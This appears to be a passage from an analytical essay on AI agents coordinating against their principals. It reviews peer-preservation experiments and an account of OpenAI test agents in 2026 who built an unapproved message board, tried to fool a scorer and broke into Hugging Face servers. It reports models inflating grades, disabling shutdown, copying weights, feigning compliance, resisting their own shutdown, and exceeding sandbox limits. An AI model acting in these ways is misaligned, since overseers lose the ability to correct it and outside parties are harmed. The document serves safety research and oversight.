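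*The Agents Called a Truce* argues that the agents succeeded in making a truce but failed as delegates, because two of the three users lost their requests in an agreement they had no part in. This fits the definition of collusion quite well, since the agents acted together towards an end that those two users had not permitted and that left them worse off. A perfectly fair contest would not have changed that, because the users had never let the agents choose the language. Sellers who call off a price war also make a truce, as the agents in Anthropic's pricing game did.

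On the other hand, the agents could not carry out all three instructions. The backend would end up in one language, so at least two users would be disappointed whatever the agents did, and a longer fight might have left all three without a working program. The payoff definition by Foxabbott and colleagues does not clearly settle the case, because it compares a new joint policy with an old one. The losing users may be no worse off than they were under the fight, but they are obviously worse off than if they had got what they asked for. An agent that gave up sabotage also took nothing from its principal, because no user had asked for sabotage.

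I think whether a truce counts as collusion depends on what the agents agreed to. Some agents stopped, cleaned up and asked for a human, which left the decision with the people entitled to make it. If that were collusion, almost any refusal to fight would be too. The agents in the tournament made the decision themselves. They could have sent the users the results as a recommendation, just as a lawyer may negotiate a settlement but needs the client's consent to accept it. Anthropic counts both kinds of ending as truces, so we can't tell from the 98 per cent figure how often the users kept the final say.

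Agents can also break each other's work when neither needs to give anything up. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, built pairs of coding tasks that can interfere with each other but can both be satisfied. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, and another wants the option of descending order. Two agents may each rewrite the same line and break the other's version, although a single line could meet both requests. When a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent received both tasks, it satisfied both 62 per cent of the time. Two agents unaware of each other did so 16 per cent of the time, even though each generally passed its own tests.

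Letting the agents exchange messages recovered only a small part of this loss. They tended to discuss the right things, but they read messages too late or agreed on a design and didn't follow it. An agent that concedes at the first sign of conflict may give away something its user could have had, so it is worth checking whether the conflict was as irreconcilable as the one in Anthropic's experiment before praising a truce.

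Truces also differ when the same agents keep meeting. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents separate tasks and private deadlines but only one shared machine to run their programs on. The agents bid credits for time on it, could message each other privately, and then voted on the order. Across more than 1,500 recorded runs with eight models, some agents developed lasting agreements and gave up an immediate advantage to honour them. One explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment."

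That agent's user waited longer because the agent kept a promise the user had never made. But an agent that keeps its word may get a better slot later, when the user needs it more, so loyalty to a peer can serve the user in the long run. Patient sellers use the same reasoning when they stick to a cartel agreement.

Kumar and colleagues observed coalitions whose members gave a slot to a favoured partner at the expense of other agents that had made similar requests. The agents were allowed to message each other privately, but the researchers had told them to decide who went first mainly by bids. A standing pact between two agents works around that rule, which makes it a fairly good example of collusion. But agents sometimes departed from the bids out of consideration too, such as when a higher bidder let another agent go first because that agent's deadline was close. An overseer who enforced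 the rule strictly would forbid both the pacts and these concessions.

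## Models that protected other models from shutdown

The scheduling agents that favoured a partner gave up only some time on a shared machine, but a model that protects another model from shutdown works against the people entitled to switch that model off. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "peer-preservation" for a model acting, without instruction, to stop people from shutting down or deleting another model.

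The researchers, from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, posted the study online around the end of March 2026 with results for seven models. The machine-learning conference ICML lists a version with eight: OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2.5. AlgeriaTech's *The Experiment That Shook AI Safety* reports that the study was published in the journal *Science* on 2 April. This is probably a mistake, since Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, called it a working paper on 3 April.

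### Six office tasks and an invented friendship

*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, describes six scenarios that test for four behaviours. In each scenario, the model works for a fictional company, OpenBrain, and receives a routine task. It then learns from the company's documents that doing the task properly will lead to the shutdown or deletion of another model, its peer. Nobody asks it to protect the peer.

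| Behaviour | Task | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated scores | Grade the peer's finances or its answers, where an honest grade means shutdown (two scenarios) | How much more often the model gave a passing grade than when the documents mentioned no shutdown |
| Disabled shutdown | Grade the peer, with access to the settings that enforce shutdown | Share of runs in which the model turned enforcement off |
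| Feigned compliance | Grade the peer and shut it down if it fails, with or without human review | How much more often the model skipped the shutdown when nobody was watching |
| Copied weights | Move or delete files on a server that holds the peer's weights (two scenarios) | Share of runs in which the weights ended up on another server |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, so a copy of the weights is a copy of the model.

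Models sometimes inflate a peer's score even when the documents don't mention shutdown, so the researchers subtracted that baseline from the rate of inflated scores. Suppose a model passes a failing peer in 30 of 50 runs when failure means shutdown, and in 10 of 50 when shutdown isn't mentioned. Its rate is 60 − 20 = 40 per cent. The researchers used no such baseline for disabled shutdown and copied weights, and tested only whether each rate was above zero. Those rates can therefore include runs in which a model copied a file out of caution or confusion.

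A low rate of feigned compliance doesn't show that a model is obedient. A model that never carries out the shutdown, whether or not it is being watched, scores zero, and open refusals don't count.

The tested model only reads a record of 47 rounds of games that it and the peer supposedly played over four weeks; the peer never appears. In one game, a player sends money, which is tripled, and the other player decides how much to return. The record gives a trusted peer a score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral peer 5.2 and a hostile peer 2.1. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperated in 14 of 15 rounds when the peer was trusted and in 2 of 15 when it was hostile. The researchers chose games because games are unrelated to grading or moving files.

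According to *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on LessWrong, the original study introduced this history in three ways: the model came across it in a company file, the system prompt mentioned it as well, or the model retrieved it from a summary of its own memories.

### Trusted, neutral and hostile peers

All eight models protected peers in some form, and did so more strongly when the record described a cooperative peer. Google's models had the highest rates. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled a trusted peer's shutdown in 99.7 per cent of trials and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro also showed all four behaviours and invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. A typical model in a typical scenario did much less to protect its peers.

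Models protected hostile peers less often than trusted ones, but they still sometimes did so. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a Lifeboat Foundation blog post, reports that Gemini 3 Flash tried to disable shutdown for a hostile peer 15 per cent of the time. That figure is second-hand, and when Potter's team reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, the results differed from the published ones. The gap between trusted and hostile peers is better established than the exact rate for either.

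Claude Haiku 4.5 protected its peers openly. It refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, called them "unethical", and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. It sometimes tried to talk the user out of the shutdown. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn she did not know why Haiku differed from the models that acted covertly.

A false passing grade undermines human oversight much more than an open refusal does, because the operator doesn't know there is anything to correct. After a refusal, the operator knows the peer is still running and can shut it down some other way. Still, if a company relies on one agent to carry out shutdowns, even an open refusal prevents the shutdown until someone steps in.

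### From protecting oneself to protecting a peer

Knowing about a peer also changed how models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials on average when it knew about a peer, compared with 1 per cent when it did not. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash considered that its shutdown would make the peer "lose its partner".

In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang found larger increases in a separate experiment. Four models evaluated themselves with no peer involved, themselves while knowing of a peer, and a peer. Knowing of a peer raised self-preservation from 1 to 43 per cent in GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. The models fell into three groups: those that overrode the shutdown strategically, those that refused on moral grounds, and those that complied fully.

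Models with a record of past companionship may have acted to survive for each other's sake, or they may have done so because having any past makes a model act more like a character with something to lose. Yang's three conditions do not include one that gives models an equally long history of solitary work, which a researcher could add to separate these effects.

Yang uses the experiment to support a three-stage account. In the first stage, a single model pretends to go along with its training so that nobody changes its preferences. In the second, a more autonomous model resorts to blackmail or espionage when people threaten to replace it. Anthropic saw this kind of behaviour when it stress-tested 16 models in 2025, though Rogelberg notes that the company had not seen it in real use. The third stage is peer-preservation. Yang uses the stages to organise the findings and does not claim that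 any family of models passes through them in order.

That caution is justified, because the third stage needs a different explanation. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials in which models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted their own shutdown to finish a simple task. A model can't finish its task once it is shut down, so it has a reason to resist even if it doesn't care about its survival. In Potter's scenarios, however, a peer's survival doesn't help the model complete its assigned task, and saving the peer usually means failing the task.

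The wording of the prompt may still matter. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research that traced earlier findings of blackmail and sabotage largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the goal. Without such language, the behaviour almost vanished. Song replied that her team's prompts did not stress the goal. They did, however, tell the model that it could not ask for clarification, needed no permission to complete its task and should keep working until there was nothing left to do. In an ordinary office, an agent unsure about deleting another model's weights could ask someone. The follow-up calls the prompts' language "agency-eliciting" and includes a test without it.

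### Replications and later models

The LessWrong replication tested five of the eight models, leaving out Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM 4.7. Protection again increased with the quality of the relationship in most scenarios. The rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The replication covered only behaviours that were statistically significant in the original study, so it could confirm those results but could not show whether the original had missed weaker effects.

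It also found no simple relationship between peer protection and either model size or reasoning. In the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, larger models generally protected peers less, though not with every increase in size. More reasoning before acting increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash, reduced it in GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and had no consistent effect in the newer Kimi K3. Developers therefore can't assume that a reviewer model will be more impartial because it is larger or reasons more.

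Press accounts of another study disagree about what it measured. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), a Russian-language report, says that researchers in Stuttgart and Oxford asked agents to supervise another system and switch it off if necessary. It reports that the agents tried to prevent their partner's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of cases, and that one used the word "murder" for a shutdown that erased the other's memory. The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) gives nearly the same figure, 38 per cent, but for agents that sabotaged their own shutdown. Until that conflict is resolved, the figure is weak evidence about whether agents protect their peers.

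The best evidence on newer models concerns milder kinds of help. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 act as if other models can benefit or suffer. In one of the seven settings, an agent could give up its place in a queue so that another agent's jobs could run. Across all the settings, Opus 4.8 showed consideration for other models in 38 per cent of cases, and the other four did so in 27 to 32 per cent.

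Cassel and colleagues point out that people who write about AI welfare count confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown as possible harms, and these are also the standard tools of oversight. An agent that wants to spare others harm may therefore have a motive to shield them from correction, although comforting a struggling agent is very different from disabling its shutdown. When the researchers asked models to build experiments that might distress other models, some refused or added safeguards, such as a way for the subject to leave, but the researchers saw no covert sabotage. They cite another 2026 study in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged research that would have removed another model's ability to withdraw consent, but only after that study's researchers had written the start of its response to express a worry about welfare.

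*Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) reports that recent models express less aversion to their own retirement than older ones, particularly older Claude models. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the companies that make them. Her finding concerns models' statements about their own retirement, and a model could accept its own retirement but still object to a peer's.

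### Loyalty, harm, role-play and solidarity

Critics objected early on that the word "peer-preservation" suggests a motive. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), Yujin Potter replied that the term describes "the outcome, not claiming an intrinsic motive". An operator whose shutdown failed may at first care only about the outcome, but the motive matters for predicting when another shutdown will fail.

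Models may protect other models because they imitate people. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios that he would expect protective behaviour from models trained on human data, because "humans are protective by default". Safety training may also give models an aversion to harm that extends too far, so that they treat ending a program like injuring someone. Or the models may be playing a role in an obviously contrived scenario. The researchers also mention the possibility of something resembling "AI solidarity", a special loyalty among AI systems. Finally, a model might save a huge file simply because companies usually don't want to lose one.

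The replication offers the most direct evidence on whether AI systems have a special loyalty to each other. It replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept the shared history. Across the four models tested, protection of the human and of the AI did not differ significantly, whereas a special loyalty should have led them to protect the AI more.

This counts against solidarity but doesn't rule it out. With 50 runs on each side and rates near one half, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 20 points, so a single comparison could fail to reveal a modest preference for AI. Being fired is also less final than deletion, so if models protected the human and the AI equally, they might value the human more.

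In Potter's follow-up, the model has to clear a server and there is room elsewhere for only one of two files. One contains the peer's weights, and the other belongs to a human partner, Sarah Chen, who has the same trust score as the peer, 9.5. In some versions, her file holds visa and tax documents. A model acting out of solidarity should save the peer, while the choice of a model that weighs harm should depend on the effects of losing each file. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to delete the company's archive of customer transactions, so such a choice can also harm people who were not part of it.

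Cassel and colleagues found a narrower kind of favouritism in Claude and Gemini, which treated models from their own family better than others. Grok treated other Grok models worse. Claude's favouritism depended more on a model's label than on its actual identity. In a procurement task, Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 in 51 per cent of cases when the researchers labelled it Opus 4.8, but to Opus 4.8 in only 15 per cent when they labelled it GPT-5.5.

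This is compatible with the replication, because a model can favour its own family over other AI systems without favouring AI systems over people. It also affects how to read Potter's results, because the model and its peer shared a family name by default (for example, Gemini Agent 1 and Gemini Agent 2). The follow-up varies the peer's family name. If protection falls sharply when a Gemini model's peer is a Claude or a Llama, family favouritism explains part of the original effect.

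A model motivated only by aversion to harm should protect friendly and hostile peers equally, since deletion harms both equally, while a model motivated only by loyalty should not protect a hostile peer. Models protected friendly peers strongly and hostile peers to some extent, which suggests a mixture of the two motives. This pattern also fits role-play, because a model that finds a glowing account of an old partner next to an order to delete that partner may guess that the story calls for protecting it.

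To test for role-play, the follow-up replaces OpenBrain with the models' real developers and moves the file tasks into working agent software with real servers. Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied weights there. In sixteen runs, however, agents inspected the weights file and found that it was nearly all zeros, and in two of these they also found the script that faked its size. The researchers saw no major change in behaviour, which could mean that the agents would have acted the same way with a real file or that they were role-playing from the start.

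The follow-up also tests whether models save a peer's weights out of ordinary caution about valuable files. The documents tell the model to move "essential files" before the server closes, and a conscientious administrator might consider a model's weights essential. The follow-up therefore includes a version in which company policy says that nobody needs the files any longer, and it compares how often models save the peer's weights with how often they save a larger, newer database of customer transactions. If they save the weights much more often, ordinary caution cannot fully explain their behavior.

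The effect of safety training is harder to test because most companies do not release models from each stage of it. The replication used OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose intermediate versions are public. Its total rate across the four behaviours was 16.3 after the first stage of fine-tuning, 17.5 after the second and 15.1 in the final model. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while feigned compliance rose from 0.7 to 5.0. Later training apparently changed the form of protection more than the amount. But the model could not use tools before fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show whether the first stage created the tendency.

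Models' written reasoning is limited evidence of why they protect other models. In 99 per cent of the transcripts where Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, it acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and justified the action, which makes simple confusion unlikely. But the justification a model gives may not be the reason it acted. In Cassel's procurement task, Claude usually explained its generosity to a supposed Claude as efficiency, and its refusal to help a supposed outsider as focus on its own work. It typically did not mention the other agent's label, even though the label had changed its behaviour.

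### Protection without an agreement

Only one model acts in Potter's experiments. The peer does not request help, is not informed that it received any, and cannot return it. The two models are therefore not colluding, although the harm to their principal is much the same as if they were.

One-sided protection can turn into coordination with little added. If two agents review each other's work and each is inclined to pass a failing peer, they end up covering for each other, like the code reviewers who secretly agreed to do so, but without any agreement or messages. Unlike rival sellers, reviewers that gain nothing by reporting each other don't need the threat of punishment to keep cooperating, so an investigator would find no evidence of an agreement or of punishment.

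The risk grows with the number of agents, because it takes only one to protect a peer. If ten agents can reach a peer's weights and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of copying them, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Adding reviewers might not help much. Anderson warns that misalignment arising from a shared situation could be correlated across copies of a model, in which case a second copy would tend to excuse the same peer as the first.

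If the agents could communicate, a model could also warn its peer of a coming review, ask others for help, or promise to return a favour. One-sided protection would also mean that some members of such a group help without expecting anything in return. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents risked their own task scores to help others, though Cassel and colleagues consider it unclear whether they did so out of concern for the others' welfare. Cassel and colleagues also stress that nobody has yet established a link between such concern and collusion in current models.

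Ordinary teamwork could strengthen models' tendency to protect each other. Potter's researchers had to invent a history of trust, but agents that work together for weeks develop a real one, and their memory files may record it. A company could reduce the risk by choosing reviewers with no shared history, or by not telling a reviewer what happens to a peer that fails. The test for inflated scores supports the second measure, because models graded more generously when they knew that a low score meant shutdown.

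However, training agents to carry out every shutdown of a peer without question would be a mistake. Ash's planted constitution contained instructions to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and an agent that resisted would have been protecting its owner. An agent needs a way to pause and ask someone with authority over the peer, through a channel the attacker does not control. Claude Haiku's open objections are closer to this than a secret rescue is, provided the agent accepts the answer.

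## How OpenAI's agents built a shared message board

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test environment found real peers, whereas the peer in Potter's experiments was only a name in a file. OpenAI had meant to keep each agent isolated, but the agents built a message board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

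Two accounts of the episode appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's inquiry, which goes back to the spring. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), focuses on the week of the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research.

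The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, and the agent must use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Every agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. But all the sandboxes fetched software packages from the same internal service, Artifactory, and the agents contacted each other through it.

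### The first notes and the rebuild that erased them

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it saved a note in Artifactory asking for an upload. In its written reasoning, it rated the chance of success as "likely no".

The next day, other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had given the agents a shared login for the service, so they did not need to exploit a security flaw.

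The model behind most of the July activity was trained with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. OpenAI later reviewed the agents' written reasoning from one of the training runs that contributed to this model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to another agent, rose sharply.

In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, responders following up on a security alert found ExploitGym agents using the service as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

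Heavy use by agents brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. Engineers took it offline and had a rebuilt copy running by 6 July, which erased the board as a side effect. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

The rebuild deleted the messages but did not change the model. The agents that restarted the board in July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed, so they may have learned the habit in training. But they also faced the same kind of blocked task and shared the same kind of service, so they could have come up with the idea independently.

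### A request for help on 8 July

OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July and launched at least tens of thousands of agents. One of them, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, had a broken task. The weakness it was supposed to use could not reveal the flag because the program discarded the relevant output. The agent had found that it could create folders in Artifactory and had noticed other agents using the service. About seven hours after creating its first test folder, it put a request for ideas in a folder name.

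Some agents had already started a smaller board elsewhere in Artifactory, but this one soon overtook it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one newcomer reasoned. PHASEONE10841 apparently did not realise that it had inspired the others. It concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time and were "a collective".

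By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95 per cent of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Most of the agents OpenAI launched that week never took part.

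### From a test score to an attack on Hugging Face

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They could have submitted their flags and received full marks, but some had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. The agents spent days trying to get past this scorer, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have. OpenAI said the effort was all "for no improvement on evaluation score".

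An agent that had seen its flag by cheating called itself "poisoned", because it expected the scorer to find the evidence and fail it. Agents with very different tasks therefore all wanted a general way to fool the scorer. About ten hours after the board opened, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes, and the newcomer began dividing up the work. While active, the newcomer issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had at some point received work that traced back to the newcomer.

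Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own test. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One volunteer had to accept "permadeath", meaning it would almost certainly fail its task if the experiment went wrong. Another tried to postpone, but apparently went ahead after a peer told it that it was poisoned anyway and that the result would "save hundreds".

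The volunteers often said they were helping their peers, and some called this altruistic, but many thought they had little to lose. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run after others urged it to, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment on the scorer, however, cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting, because it decided that what the others would learn didn't justify the risk to its score. The agents were clearly willing to help each other, but there is weaker evidence that they would give up a task they expected to pass.

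On 8 July agents were already using the board to ask for test material hosted on Hugging Face. The next morning PHASEONE10841 noticed that the site held restricted records of another model's attempts at a similar test. After it posted about them, other agents began looking for a way to log in. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July the same agent got one of the company's servers to disclose internal data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack. By that afternoon, about 60 per cent of the board's traffic concerned it. Agents eventually ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

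The attack faded almost as quickly as it had grown. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the agents' runs, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The agents had found little there that would help them fool a scorer.

This was collusion as safety researchers use the term. The agents used an unsanctioned channel to pursue an end OpenAI had not permitted, and Hugging Face suffered much of the harm. However, it looked little like a price cartel. The investigators noticed no free-riding and only a few explicit trades of favours. This pattern fits agents with the complementary interests that Hammond and colleagues describe.

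### Why agents joined the attack

To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, around 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July. The analysts could give each agent several tags.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
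| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The analysts also assigned each agent a main motive. About 60 per cent mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and roughly 30 per cent wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. This revises the first public explanation, given on 21 July, in which OpenAI (2026) described its models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution and said that they had gone to Hugging Face for the answers. The two explanations differ less than they seem to, because an agent could want another model's records either to copy an answer or to learn how the scorer had judged it. The investigators did not have time to check the tags carefully.

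The low figure for helping peers is consistent with all the volunteering, because information about the scorer would have helped the agent that found it as well as everyone else on the board. An agent could therefore serve the group without citing the group as its reason. An overseer who saw only the agents' actions could not have told the 21 from the rest.

Of 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90 per cent took part, some perhaps only briefly. The investigators counted only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. The figure therefore measures how agents behaved after settling into a group largely devoted to cheating, not how likely an ordinary agent would be to join such an attack.

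### Impossible tasks and training for teamwork

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. If each discussed task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

A task that nobody has solved may still be possible. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. If that holds for the whole set, only 198 tasks are unsolved but at least 269 cannot be solved as intended. Models would then have already obtained correct flags for dozens of those tasks by some other route, and a scorer that checked only the flag would have given them credit.

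OpenAI found the same lesson in its training records. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original broke into the place where it was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them in ways their tasks did not allow. The model also rarely gave up, so agents had a reason to look for help when their tasks proved impossible. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to end up on the message board.

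OpenAI believes that the agents' habit of turning to each other generalised from multi-agent training, in which a model learns to delegate work to other agents through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised a channel. Typically one agent left a note in a shared system, often as a reminder to itself, and another agent found it and inferred that other agents were present. Training then rewarded the resulting collaboration.

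OpenAI's explanation is plausible and fits the note of 12 May. But OpenAI reached it by reading old transcripts, which can show that the behaviour grew without showing what caused it. Even without multi-agent training, a persistent agent might discover that other agents are useful. A stronger test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the collaboration tool and one without, and give both the same impossible tasks in a shared environment.

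A case reported by the UK AI Security Institute suggests that the problem is not limited to OpenAI. Anderson recounts that the institute announced in early August that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project during a cybersecurity test and had pressured the project's maintainer. Instances of the model coordinated with agents in other test runs through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. The institute says no harm resulted. Anderson considers this coordination less egregious than that of OpenAI's agents. He suspects that Anthropic similarly trains its models to work as subagents, and argues that confirming this would help show how readily such behaviour emerges. He would be less worried if subagent training largely explained the behaviour than if agents had learned to recruit each other as a general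 strategy for getting results.

### Whether the board made its members worse

Anderson, who wrote without the investigators' findings, argued that the group had made its members' failings worse, since agents cited their peers' conduct as a reason to continue. But he added that an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat, so the group may have mostly encouraged agents in what they were doing anyway.

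The investigation supports his account of how agents found the board. They usually came across it while searching Artifactory for a way to cheat, and most of them had impossible tasks.

Direct evidence also shows that peers changed what agents did after they arrived. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a peer posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The agent treated the post as authorisation, although the peer had no more authority over Hugging Face than it did. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents are "not thoroughly discerning" about whom they collaborate with.

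The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent on 11 July. This doesn't prove that they joined because others had, since the rise began just after an agent had demonstrated a way into Hugging Face. The attack had started to look worthwhile, which gave even an agent indifferent to its peers more reason to join. But a few agents read the board, called the attack unethical and kept out of it, though the investigators found none that alerted a person.

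The most likely explanation combines the two views. Impossible tasks and a readiness to cheat led agents to the board, where shared discoveries, assignments and a sense of permission then led them to go much further than cheating on a test. OpenAI could measure how much each contributed by rerunning the same tasks with no board, with a board that carried only technical findings, and with one that also carried appeals and approvals. If agents attacked outsiders as often with only the technical findings as with the full board, social influence would matter less than it appears to from the transcripts.

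The agents in July ran without the system prompt and supporting software that OpenAI uses in its products. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with that prompt and software.

### Six days on site

The independent investigation cannot check OpenAI's explanation of where the behaviour came from. OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. These limits excluded the training runs in May, how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI's claim about multi-agent training therefore rests on its own review.

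Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, but OpenAI later estimated that these covered only around 30 per cent of the relevant activity. With the final set of about 1,300, they could trace 93 of 100 sampled board messages to the exact action that posted them and link six more to a particular agent. They estimate that this set covered slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

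OpenAI could remove anything from the investigators' account that was not already public. It let them print only thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning word for word, so many of the account's quotations are paraphrases. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where noted. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They also acknowledge making some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

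A more unusual weakness is that an AI did most of the analysis. No team could have read so much material in six days, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make the agents' conduct seem more innocent, or their teamwork more impressive, than it was. The investigators saw no sign that the analysts had lied, but could not rule it out. At least 96 transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified, although every case the investigators found was an obvious small test.

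Despite these problems, the size of the board is fairly certain, because the messages survived in storage and a program could count them. The agents' motives are much less certain, since the findings about them depend on one AI's reading of what another AI wrote.

### OpenAI's response

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, a few hours before agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Staff connected the two events the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

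Responders stopped the ExploitGym runs, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. Responders had to do more than clear away the messages, because on 19 July agents running on a different internal model had found material that earlier agents left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. Agents can evidently help later ones without any contact between them.

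The company also paused RL training on the models it planned to release. The newsletter thezvi reports that training of the next model, Astra, stopped for two weeks. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". On 26 August the largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI now requires automated monitors to read the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in RL training or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but this estimate benefits from hindsight because the company improved its monitoring after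 studying the incident. Faster detection alone would not have been enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that staff had already found the board when they let the test continue on 27 June. The rule about pausing addresses that failure more directly than better monitoring does.

OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models. It is expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses a real problem, since many of the tasks on the board had never been solved. The company is also building exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. This is harder to get right, because an agent that learned to ignore its peers altogether would have ignored the six-minute deadline, but also Doug's warning to Mira.

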